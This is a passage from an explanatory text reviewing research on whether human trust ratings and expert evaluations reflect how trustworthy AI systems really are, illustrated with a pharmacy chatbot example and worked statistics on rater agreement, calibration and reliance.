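The best-known evidence about lay raters of medical answers comes from Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "no" or "maybe". The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

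They recruited 300 people for three experiments. In the one that measured trust, 96 participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them:

| Source of the answer | Called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |

Participants rated the less accurate AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers. They rated the more accurate AI answers slightly higher, but the gap of 0.20 points is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. A pharmacy that saw an average of 4.06 would have no reason to suspect that physicians doubted the answers.

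The study is weaker evidence that people trust dangerous advice. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so the category could include answers that nobody had called wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up, three of them rated AI answers lower than doctors' answers, while six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, saw no significant difference. Knowing the source may not fully explain this, because the two groups were different people, but the original accuracy labels may have been too harsh. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients.

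GPT-3 is obsolete, but a small study of later models found a similar gap between physicians and the public. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 medical questions from Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models and judged GPT-5 the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm. The lay raters liked all three about equally.

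This contrast may come partly from the questions, since the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm while the lay people rated how trustworthy the advice was and how easily they could understand and act on it. Lay people did trust Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. But they found GPT-5's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. If the pharmacy chose between versions of its chatbot by asking customers which was clearer, it might pick the less complete one.

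### What experts miss

Using experts instead of customers as raters doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the AI's errors. In Dong, Lin and Lee's *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the changes.

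The experts disagreed with the AI in 44% of their ratings of the 26 planted errors and in 10% of their ratings of scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the errors when the planted score was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. The researchers left out errors that nobody could verify from the video alone, so the experts might have caught fewer in ordinary work.

Suppose pharmacists performed equally well on 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 50 are wrong. One pharmacist reading them all would catch 22 of the wrong ones and miss 28. They would also object to 95 of the 950 correct answers, so fewer than one in five of their objections would be right. A second check of every objection would remove the false alarms but wouldn't catch the 28 missed errors.

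The experts changed only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score. Keeping a score is the right response to a wrong suggestion, so the first figure isn't a sign of stubbornness. But they may have missed chances to improve when the AI was right. Where the AI's scores were unaltered, the average error in the experts' scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. That gain is uncertain because no comparison group scored the videos twice without AI, and because the reference scores came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments. With reference scores based only on the experts' original ratings, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

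All twelve experts missed an error in a biology video, which placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI judge pointed it out. One expert had said they lacked the knowledge to judge the matter. The experts knew about teaching but were not experts in every subject taught.

### What agreement statistics measure

Where there is no answer key, researchers often check whether raters agree with each other. Suppose two pharmacists rate four chatbot answers from 1 to 5. One gives them 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the other gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. Common statistics describe their agreement very differently:

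- Exact agreement is 0%, because they never choose the same number.
- The correlation is 1, because they rank the answers identically and with the same gaps.
- The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.77. In the version used here, it estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, counting one pharmacist's strictness against agreement.

If the pharmacy only wants to know which answer is best, the correlation is the relevant figure. If it will reject any answer that scores below 3, it matters who is on duty, because the pharmacists disagree about one answer in four.

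In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read the same 180 AI-written texts and rated from 1 to 5 how trustworthy each would feel to an average reader. One averaged 3.53 and the other 2.75. They chose the same number 46% of the time, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.39. If a researcher had hired only one of them, the choice would have determined whether the average rating fell above or below the middle of the scale. The annotators were also guessing at other people's reactions, and may have imagined different readers. If the pharmacy wants to know how its chatbot seems to customers, it can avoid this guesswork by asking them.

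The same two annotators agreed much more when they compared texts in pairs and said which seemed more trustworthy, or called it a tie. They gave the same answer for 174 of 200 pairs, or 87%. They would have agreed on about 39% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which gives roughly (0.87 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.79.

Comparisons help because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two texts is better. But they don't show whether either text is good enough, which the pharmacy needs to know before it calls its chatbot trustworthy. Raters can also disagree often when the choice is hard. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on only 55% of comparisons between AI-written reports. Counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement raised the figure to 83%. Agreement was also higher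 when the systems differed more in quality, so an agreement figure depends on the systems compared as well as the raters.

### Disagreement on principle

Some disagreements persist because raters want different things from the system. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, to invented messages about mental-health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated each answer on eight qualities, using detailed descriptions of every point on the scale. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality.

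Agreement was lowest on whether the AI made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including almost all of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high scores only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

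One psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the answer would encourage someone to seek help, and the third emphasised the person's cultural background. They disagreed more about answers on suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention-deficit disorder, but the difference was modest (an average deviation of 0.60 against 0.46 on a five-point scale).

The ICC is low partly because a rater who gives nearly every answer a 2 hardly distinguishes between them, which leaves little for the others to agree with. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each view is in the profession. But judging by the interviews, longer training probably wouldn't have resolved the disagreement unless it had persuaded someone to give up a considered view.

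Averaging one psychiatrist's 2 with another's 4 gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they start, and that researchers keep the ratings from different approaches separate. For the pharmacy, some of these disputes are policy decisions. It should decide whether the chatbot must always say that it isn't a pharmacist, and explain why. Checking whether an answer contains the reminder then takes no expertise.

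### What averaging can and can't remove

If raters differ only through random error, the pharmacy can make its results more reliable by hiring more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. It is the formula given earlier for Cronbach's alpha, with *k* as the number of raters and *r* as the reliability of a single rater.

A panel can produce consistent scores even if its members individually don't. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, the mean of ten raters has a reliability of (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81. Jafari and colleagues found an overall ICC of 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three, which matches the same formula.

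But averaging doesn't remove an error that every rater shares. Suppose one rater's scores have a standard deviation of one point and a reliability of 0.3. The rater's random error then has a standard deviation of about 0.84 points, which averaging over ten raters reduces to 0.26. If every rater also gives an extra point to answers written in confident prose, the average score for those answers will be a full point too high, however many raters the pharmacy hires.

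The bonus that raters all give to confident answers also raises their measured agreement. If half the answers are confident, and confidence is unrelated to quality, the reliability of a single rater rises from 0.30 to 0.44 because the raters all reward the same irrelevant feature. A high ICC therefore doesn't rule out a shared bias.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as better, even if the references weren't credible or relevant. It also found that evaluators who gave the same score explained it differently, so matching scores don't show that raters noticed the same things.

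Raters can also share gaps in their knowledge. If twelve experts each had an independent 44% chance of noticing an error, all twelve would miss it only about once in a thousand times. The twelve teachers who missed the mistake about DNA weren't independent, because they probably lacked the same knowledge. Adding one cell biologist would have improved the chance of catching it more than adding another dozen teachers.

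### When the system knows more than its raters

A chatbot may eventually answer questions about drug interactions better than any pharmacist the company can hire. A pharmacist who disagrees with it may then be wrong, and an overall rating would score the better answer lower. The pharmacist may still be able to check the answer, because confirming a claim is often easier than coming up with it. If the chatbot warns that two drugs compete for the same liver enzyme and cites a trial, the pharmacist can look up the enzyme and read the trial. A claim that two drugs are safe together is harder to check, because the pharmacist may also overlook a danger that the chatbot missed.

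Replacing the overall rating with smaller questions helps. The pharmacist could say whether the chatbot identified both drugs, whether the cited trial exists, whether it supports the warning, and whether the dose is right. Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that overall preferences are a poor substitute for such questions. An AI judge's scores for how fully reports covered a topic agreed with experts' overall preferences on about 25% of pairs. When the researchers asked the experts directly about coverage, agreement rose to about 60%. Agreement on whether sources supported the reports' claims also improved once the experts and the AI judge examined the same claims.

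Splitting a rating into smaller questions doesn't help if raters answer them all from one general impression. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated the severity and the likelihood of harm separately, but the two scores correlated at 0.91. Each question should therefore require the rater to look at a different piece of evidence.

Raters also need time. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also judged relevance, coverage and citations. At the German drug information centre, a senior physician discusses and approves every draft answer before it goes out. If a pharmacy pays its raters per answer and expects one a minute, their ratings will mostly reflect how the answers look at first glance.

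Reference answers reduce how much the rater has to know. A junior pharmacist with an up-to-date interaction database can mark answers about unfamiliar drugs. But a reference can be out of date, and a chatbot whose answer reflects a newer study would then lose marks for being right. When the chatbot's answer conflicts with the reference, the pharmacy should show a specialist both versions without saying which came from the chatbot, given how differently the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study judged answers when they knew the source.

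Another AI model can point out possible errors, as the AI judge did with the biology video. It is most useful when a person can verify what it points out, and less useful as a replacement for that person. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites evidence that AI judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. The paper also argues that a model that is weak at a task may be limited in its ability to judge it. If the chatbot and the AI judge learned from the same incomplete sources, they may overlook the same interaction.

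The pharmacy can test its raters, with or without such help, by mixing answers it knows to be wrong in with the others, much as Dong and colleagues did. In principle, it can then use the results to correct its estimate of the chatbot's error rate. Suppose raters catch 44% of planted errors, object to 10% of correct answers, and object to 11.7% of the chatbot's answers overall. The estimated error rate is (0.117 − 0.10) / (0.44 − 0.10), or 5%. But if the true false-alarm rate is 11%, the estimate drops to about 2%, so the pharmacy needs to know its raters' accuracy precisely. The pharmacy can also plant only known errors. Raters will probably do worse on mistakes that no specialist has yet recognised, and those mistakes matter more as the system becomes more capable than its raters.

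For some tasks, a computer can do the checking. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, so nobody has to trust the system or be as good at mathematics. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, but that is usually much easier than following the proof. The same approach works for some software. Programmers could prove that a conventional program for looking up pairs of drugs never skips an entry in the pharmacy's database, but not that the database lists every dangerous combination or that a customer will remember to mention a supplement such as St John's wort.

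## Comparing ratings with how trustworthy the system is

To use customers' ratings as evidence about its chatbot, the pharmacy has to show that a worse chatbot would have got lower ratings. That means measuring the chatbot's quality without asking the raters, then checking whether ratings rise and fall with that quality.

### How a system's quality can affect a rating

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which explains how people form such judgements. The model draws on psychologists' accounts of how people judge each other's personalities. People can't see extraversion, so they infer it from cues such as talking a lot and wearing bright colours. They can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly either, so they judge it from cues such as an error, a test result or a company's logo.

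Consider a customer on a blood thinner who has asked the chatbot about five other medicines and now rates it 6 out of 7. The chatbot misses one dangerous combination in twenty. In the model, an accurate assessment depends on four conditions, and her rating can go wrong at each:

- Relevance: the cue has to go with the quality she is judging. She likes the chatbot's friendly tone, but a company can give any chatbot a friendly tone, however many combinations it misses.
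- Availability: she must have access to the cue. Test results would be highly relevant, but the pharmacy hasn't published them, and nobody tells her whether the five answers were right.
- Detection: she must notice the cue. If the pharmacy publishes the results behind a small grey link, she will probably never see them.
- Use: she must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. She may read about the misses and still go by her own five good experiences.

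Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which lay people's assessments depended more on a few personal experiences than on large-scale testing. But five good answers are weak evidence. Even if all five questions had been about dangerous combinations, this chatbot would have had a 77% chance of catching them all, compared with 99.5% for a chatbot that misses one in a thousand, so her experience hardly distinguishes the two. People also tend to give an error more weight if it comes early.

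The pharmacy can use the model to decide what to fix. For example, teaching customers to read test results won't help if no results are available. A customer can also use every available cue sensibly and still be wrong, and Schlicker and colleagues warn against blaming people for this.

The model doesn't predict how much weight people will give each cue, which is left to experiments. So if ratings don't reflect a fault, the pharmacy needs to run further experiments to find out why. For example, it could show some customers the test results directly. If their ratings change, the other customers probably hadn't seen the results. If their ratings stay the same, customers may be misreading the results or giving them little weight.

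### When one assessment becomes a cue for the next

Most customers rely partly on other people's assessments of a system, such as a developer's test report, a certificate or a colleague's recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, and they call cues that come from the system itself primary.

Relying on someone else's assessment of an AI system saves people work, but information can get lost. Suppose a developer tests a pharmacy's chatbot on 1,000 pairs of medicines, 50 of them dangerous to take together, and tells the pharmacy only that the chatbot was right 95% of the time. A program that always answered "safe" would also be right 95% of the time, but would miss all 50 dangerous pairs. The pharmacy, which has no other figure, calls the chatbot trustworthy on its website. A customer takes this to mean that the chatbot is safe for someone on a blood thinner, which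 nobody has checked.

People sometimes lie when they assess a system, and Schlicker and colleagues mention the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Everyone in this example was honest, but honest assessors may still apply different standards. The developer may have wanted to beat an earlier version, while the pharmacy may have wanted fewer phone calls. Schlicker and colleagues therefore recommend that a "trustworthy AI" label come with a summary of the standards behind it.

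Ratings also become secondary cues once the pharmacy publishes them. New customers who see "6 out of 7" beside the chat window may give a 6 partly because of it. A thousand ratings could then contain little more information than the first fifty. If the pharmacy uses ratings as evidence, it should collect them from customers who haven't seen the average.

### Varying the system's quality

In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) argues for experiments that vary the system itself. He writes that most studies of explanations give people a trust questionnaire after explaining a system to them, and count higher trust as a success. He objects that researchers usually don't know how much trust the system deserves, so they can't tell whether the increase is an improvement. A good explanation of a bad system should lower trust,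 as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies.

Miller also holds that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. People who trust every system will trust the good ones too, but only by coincidence. To tell the difference, researchers have to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether trust changes as well. For the pharmacy, the procedure would be as follows:

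1. Fix the task, for example answering customers' typed questions about whether two medicines are safe together. "Health advice" would be too broad.
2. Choose a standard that doesn't depend on the raters. This could be the share of dangerous combinations the chatbot catches (accuracy), how much that share falls when customers misspell brand names (robustness), and whether it is the same for questions in Spanish and English (fairness).
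3. Prepare several versions that differ in quality but have the same manner.
4. Let people try them on invented cases, with the information that real customers would have, and collect their ratings.
5. Check whether better versions get higher ratings.

To make a worse version of the chatbot, it would be better to use an earlier version or copy mistakes it has actually made than to add random errors. Random errors are easy to add, but they may be unlike the errors a real chatbot makes. Anyone would notice a warning that aspirin is dangerous with tap water, but an answer that leaves out a warning about a herbal remedy looks ordinary. If ratings fall only when the added errors are absurd, we learn little about how people would rate answers with real ones.

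Participants also need something to lose, so Miller suggests small bonuses for good performance, or points in a game. In one experiment by his group, participants set up their own leaderboard and asked to take part again without pay. He cautions that such results don't carry over to high-stakes decisions.

Miller describes three designs that other researchers have used:

- Each participant tries two systems of different quality, then picks one of them to do each of several new tasks, without seeing its answers first.
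- Each participant tries only one system, better or worse depending on the group, then chooses for each task between using it and working alone.
- Everyone uses the same system, and the researchers select cases that it gets right and cases that it gets wrong.

In all three designs, participants can also fill in a trust questionnaire. The design with two systems makes differences easier to notice, because people can compare the systems directly. But the pharmacy's customers see only one chatbot, so the design with one system per person is a better test of whether their ratings would reveal a fault. The design with selected cases shows whether people can tell good answers from bad ones, but it requires knowing the right answers.

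Miller thinks that field studies that can't vary trustworthiness don't truly measure the effect of explanations on trust. Companies can often vary it, because they change their systems all the time. When the pharmacy has an improved version of its chatbot, it can give that version to a random half of its customers a month early and compare the two halves' ratings, without making the chatbot worse for anyone.

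*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers work published from 2012 to mid-2022 on whether people trust AI systems as much as they should. About 40% of the papers measured this with ratings, 26% with behaviour and 20% with both, while the rest had no user study. Among the studies that used ratings, the most common method was to vary the system's quality. In one experiment, the system was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Other studies compared ratings with the fixed reliability of a single system. The review criticises this method because a system's appearance and behaviour can also affect ratings.

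### When trustworthiness has many parts

As Borsboom's argument about indices implies, an overall standard of trustworthiness depends on how much weight accuracy, privacy and other qualities get, and people don't agree on the weights. Schlicker and colleagues accept that there are no fixed weights and define actual trustworthiness as the degree to which a system meets a particular person's standards for a particular task. A novice might consider a diagnostic program trustworthy if it is 85% accurate, while an expert who can do better unaided might demand 95%. Trustworthiness can also differ between people with the same standard. A program that recognises melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets a standard of 90% for a patient with light skin but not for one with dark skin.

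This definition correctly makes trustworthiness depend on who is relying on the system and for what. But it also implies, as Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge, that a system becomes more trustworthy when people lower their standards. The pharmacy could then make its chatbot more trustworthy by this definition by persuading customers to expect less, even though the chatbot would harm just as many of them. It is better to judge a company's claim against a fixed standard that is stated openly.

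Research on trustworthy AI often leaves the standard for trustworthiness vague or untested. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics. Of these, 21 discussed transparency, 12 accountability and 12 explainability, but only three discussed safety and only three reliability. Transparency mainly helps people find out about a system's other qualities, and a transparent chatbot can still miss combinations. According to the review, researchers also confuse measuring trust with measuring the properties that deserve it. The review found no explicit attempt in 34 of the 43 papers to verify or validate the approach to trustworthiness.

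Experimenters can avoid the need for agreed weights by changing one property at a time. If two versions of the chatbot are equally private, fair and easy to use, but one catches more of the dangerous combinations, that version is more trustworthy on any sensible weighting. Ratings that don't favour it fail to reflect this difference. Weights matter only when each version is better in some respect, for example if one catches 99% of combinations but shares data and the other catches 95% and doesn't. Without agreed weights, overall ratings then can't be right or wrong about which version deserves more trust, though separate ratings of accuracy and privacy can.

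### Why 5.2 out of 7 can't be compared with 87%

Converting a trust rating to a percentage and comparing it with a system's accuracy gives a meaningless result, because the rating doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Suppose customers rate their trust in a chatbot at 5.2 out of 7, and the chatbot answers 87% of questions correctly. Dividing 5.2 by 7 gives 74%, which suggests that customers trust the chatbot 13 points too little. But the scale starts at 1, so 5.2 is also 70% of the way from the bottom to the top, which makes the gap 17 points. If a wrong answer could kill them, customers might rate a chatbot 5.2 even if they expect it to be right 99% of the time.

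Schlicker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the phrase "calibrated trust", which some researchers use to mean that trust matches accuracy. They find it unclear how a degree of trust could match a characteristic of a system. The pharmacy can get around this problem in two ways. It can ask for estimates in the same unit as the standard, like the earlier question about how many of every 100 dangerous combinations the chatbot would catch. Or it can keep the ratings and check only whether better systems get higher ones.

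Estimates in the same unit can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose that two groups of people try three systems and estimate how accurate each one is:

| True accuracy | First group's average estimate | Second group's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 45% |
| 75% | 88% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% |

The first group barely tells the systems apart. Its estimates rise by only 5 points while the systems' accuracy rises by 30. The second group's estimates rise by the full 30 points but are always 15 points too low. In Lee and See's terms, the first group has poor resolution, while the second has perfect resolution but poor calibration.

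Common summary statistics can hide this difference. The first group's average error is 12.7 points and the second's is 15, so the first looks slightly better. Both groups rank the systems correctly, and the correlation between estimates and true accuracy is nearly the same, 0.99 for the first group and 1 for the second, because correlation doesn't measure how far apart the estimates are. The slope, which is the number of points the estimate rises for each extra point of accuracy, does show the difference. It is about 0.17 for the first group and 1 for the second. A report should give the slope as well as the average error.

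Testing only one system would be even more misleading. The first group rates the 90% system exactly right, so a researcher who tested only that system would conclude that the group's members are excellent judges, even though they would give much the same rating to a system that is wrong four times in ten.

The second group's errors are also easier to correct, because the researcher can add 15 points to each estimate. With the first group, the researcher has to stretch the estimates sixfold, which multiplies any random error by six too. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of telling the worst system from the best would require about 140 people per system from the first group, but only about six from the second. Both corrections assume that the pattern holds for new systems and new raters.

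The errors also have different consequences. Suppose a system is worth using only if it is at least 80% accurate. The first group would use all three systems, including the two that aren't good enough, while the second would use none and lose the benefit of the good one. For advice about medicines, the first group's mistake is probably worse.

If the pharmacy has only ratings, it can check whether they rank the systems in the right order, but this provides less information. Average ratings of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 for the three systems would put them in the right order without showing whether people trust any of them too much. The 2023 review by Mehrotra and colleagues gives the example of a nearly perfect system that gets low trust and a perfect one that gets slightly more. The better system gets more trust, but still far too little. Three systems are also too few for a convincing test, because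 random averages would put them in the right order one time in six. With five systems, the chance is one in 120.

### Whether ratings respond to real faults

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about a system's weaknesses improves their judgement. In the study, 418 adults in the UK each judged 15 outputs of a program that estimates whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. Before starting, one group saw no example outputs, a second saw examples in which the program was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unsure, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the program's answer.

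For every output, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The best estimators of accuracy won a bonus, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate their trust in either direction. Compared with seeing no examples, the warning made a small and inconsistent difference to these ratings and no reliable difference to a 30-item trust questionnaire. Participants' ratings also didn't get closer to the program's performance as they worked through the 15 cases. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses but didn't reveal them, so participants couldn't find out when they had misjudged the program.

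Ventura and colleagues have weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that the cases people saw mattered far more than what they had read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the program did better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for an average of 30.6% of the variation in the gap between trust ratings and various measures of performance, while the introductory information added only 3.2%. But the gap depends on performance as well as on the ratings. If everyone rated every case 70, and the program was right on 60% of one set and 80% of another, the gap would be +10 for the first set and −10 for the second. The set would then explain all the variation in the gap, even though the ratings were all the same. In the ratings themselves, the set accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the information for a further 5.4%, so the two mattered about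 equally.

In the study, ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy at 0.91, and trust and estimated accuracy at 0.87. Part of this agreement may come from placing three similar sliders together. Still, if people answer all three questions nearly the same way, the pharmacy loses little information by asking only for estimated accuracy, which it can check against the system's actual accuracy.

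In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, the researchers had replaced an irrelevant cue with a relevant one.

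In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one picture and story, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, but the researchers had altered the rest to omit an important step, contradict itself or invent a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

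| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust ratings fell by about a point for an invented detail or a contradiction, but by only 0.37 for a missing step. Participants who missed an error trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as those who had read sound reasoning. The small drop for missing steps matters because they were also the most common fault when the researchers examined reasoning from six AI models. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people often leave out obvious steps. But a chatbot could also leave out a warning about a drug, and nothing on the screen would draw attention to the omission.

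Ratings would probably fall less in ordinary use, because the researchers asked participants about errors before asking them to rate their trust, which must have put some of them on their guard. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors (40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording), but average trust was 2.70 in both cases.

Agreement with the verdict and trust correlated at 0.82, and Park and colleagues describe agreement as the dominant influence on trust. They may be right, but they measured agreement rather than varying it experimentally, so something else could have affected both ratings. Someone who spots a contradiction may lower both, and someone who likes AI may give high ratings for both. A stronger test would first ask people for their own view of the story, then randomly show them a verdict that matches it or one that doesn't, with equally good reasoning. If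 agreement does drive trust, people's ratings will be least informative about systems that tell them what they already believe.

### Changing the description but not the system

Ratings that measure quality should also stay the same when only irrelevant cues change. The pharmacy can test this by changing only its description of the chatbot.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested a warning made by many critics, that describing software in human terms makes people trust it too much. The study used 954 people and eight pairs of imaginary products, such as two tutoring apps. In each pair, one description used human-like language, such as saying that the product knows or decides things, and the other avoided it. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people picked the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices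 (51%), which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

Although the overall figure doesn't show it, people preferred the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, but not of most other products. Plain language sometimes misled people. One participant favoured a product because "this one doesn't use neural networks", but it was also supposed to be an AI system, and its description just didn't mention them. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect on how much people trust a product, because they had to choose one even if they distrusted both. Inie and colleagues also tested only descriptions, and a chatbot that talks like a person may have a stronger effect.

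The word "trustworthy" may affect some answers more than others. In Dorsch and Deroy's *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then answered questions about AI that assists drivers. Those who read about trustworthy AI agreed more that such systems care about people's well-being and would be easy to learn to use. But they didn't consider the systems more competent, were no more willing to use them, and had about the same overall acceptance of them.

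The result for ease of use is fragile because, with eight separate questions, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one will show a difference this large by accident. The result for well-being is stronger, but the guidelines for trustworthy AI mentioned caring about ethical norms, so participants may have been repeating what they had just read. Dorsch and Deroy also had no group without a label, so the study can't show whether "trustworthy" raised the ratings or "reliable" lowered them.

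The pharmacy could run a cleaner test by showing the word "trustworthy" to a random half of its new customers, with the same chatbot and no other text. If the word alone raises ratings by 0.3 points, a 0.3-point rise after an update is hard to interpret when the pharmacy also rewrote its website that month.

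## Comparing ratings with what people do

A customer who rates their trust in a pharmacy's chatbot 6 out of 7 may still ring the pharmacist before taking anything. Another may rate it 3 and follow its advice because the pharmacy is closed. Researchers measure how often ratings and behaviour differ in this way by asking people how much they trust a system and then recording whether they follow its advice.

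### How strongly trust ratings predict reliance

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) averages 25 correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they used it or agreed with it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Someone in the more trusting half of a group had roughly a 55% chance of being in the half that relied more on the system, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

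The 25 correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Part of this spread is noise. The correlation of 0.71 came from six people, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. Some groups of participants also supplied several of the correlations, so together they provide less evidence than 25 independent correlations would.

A later review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found that the average correlation across people was "quite low". In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Ratings and use can therefore rise together when a system improves, even if ratings are a poor guide to which people will use it. The pharmacy may learn more from ratings when it compares two versions of its chatbot than when it compares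 two customers, though use will probably change less than ratings do.

The studies that Patton averaged date from 1992 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Newer results vary just as much. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI that helps people check facts, trust correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, accounting for 18% of the variation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US military aviators who did four simulated flying tasks at once. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their scores on the Jian scale predicted how much they used the automation, although those who used it more performed better. But a study of 17 people will probably miss any correlation across individuals much below 0.6.

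### Asking about one piece of advice

A questionnaire may predict behaviour better if it asks about the advice the person has just read. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) wrote five statements about trust, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and five about distrust.

In Kopka and colleagues' main test, 385 people in the UK each read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor within days, and waiting at home. They then read an AI model's advice, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. The researchers counted a switch to the AI's recommendation as reliance. Only the 146 people who had first disagreed with the AI could switch, so the correlations below include only them.

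| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA, trust | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| TAIGHA, distrust | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Jian scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

The TAIGHA trust score clearly predicted switching better than people's general propensity to trust technology did. Its advantage over the Jian scale is less certain. By a rough calculation, a gap this large would appear about one time in eleven even if the two scales predicted switching equally well.

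Two features of the study probably made ratings on the new scale match people's behaviour more closely. Two of the scale's five trust statements are about following or relying on the advice, which is close to asking about the behaviour itself. People also gave their ratings after making their final choice, and someone who has just taken the AI's advice has a reason to say they feel comfortable with it. If the pharmacy wants to claim that ratings predict reliance, it should collect them before customers decide.

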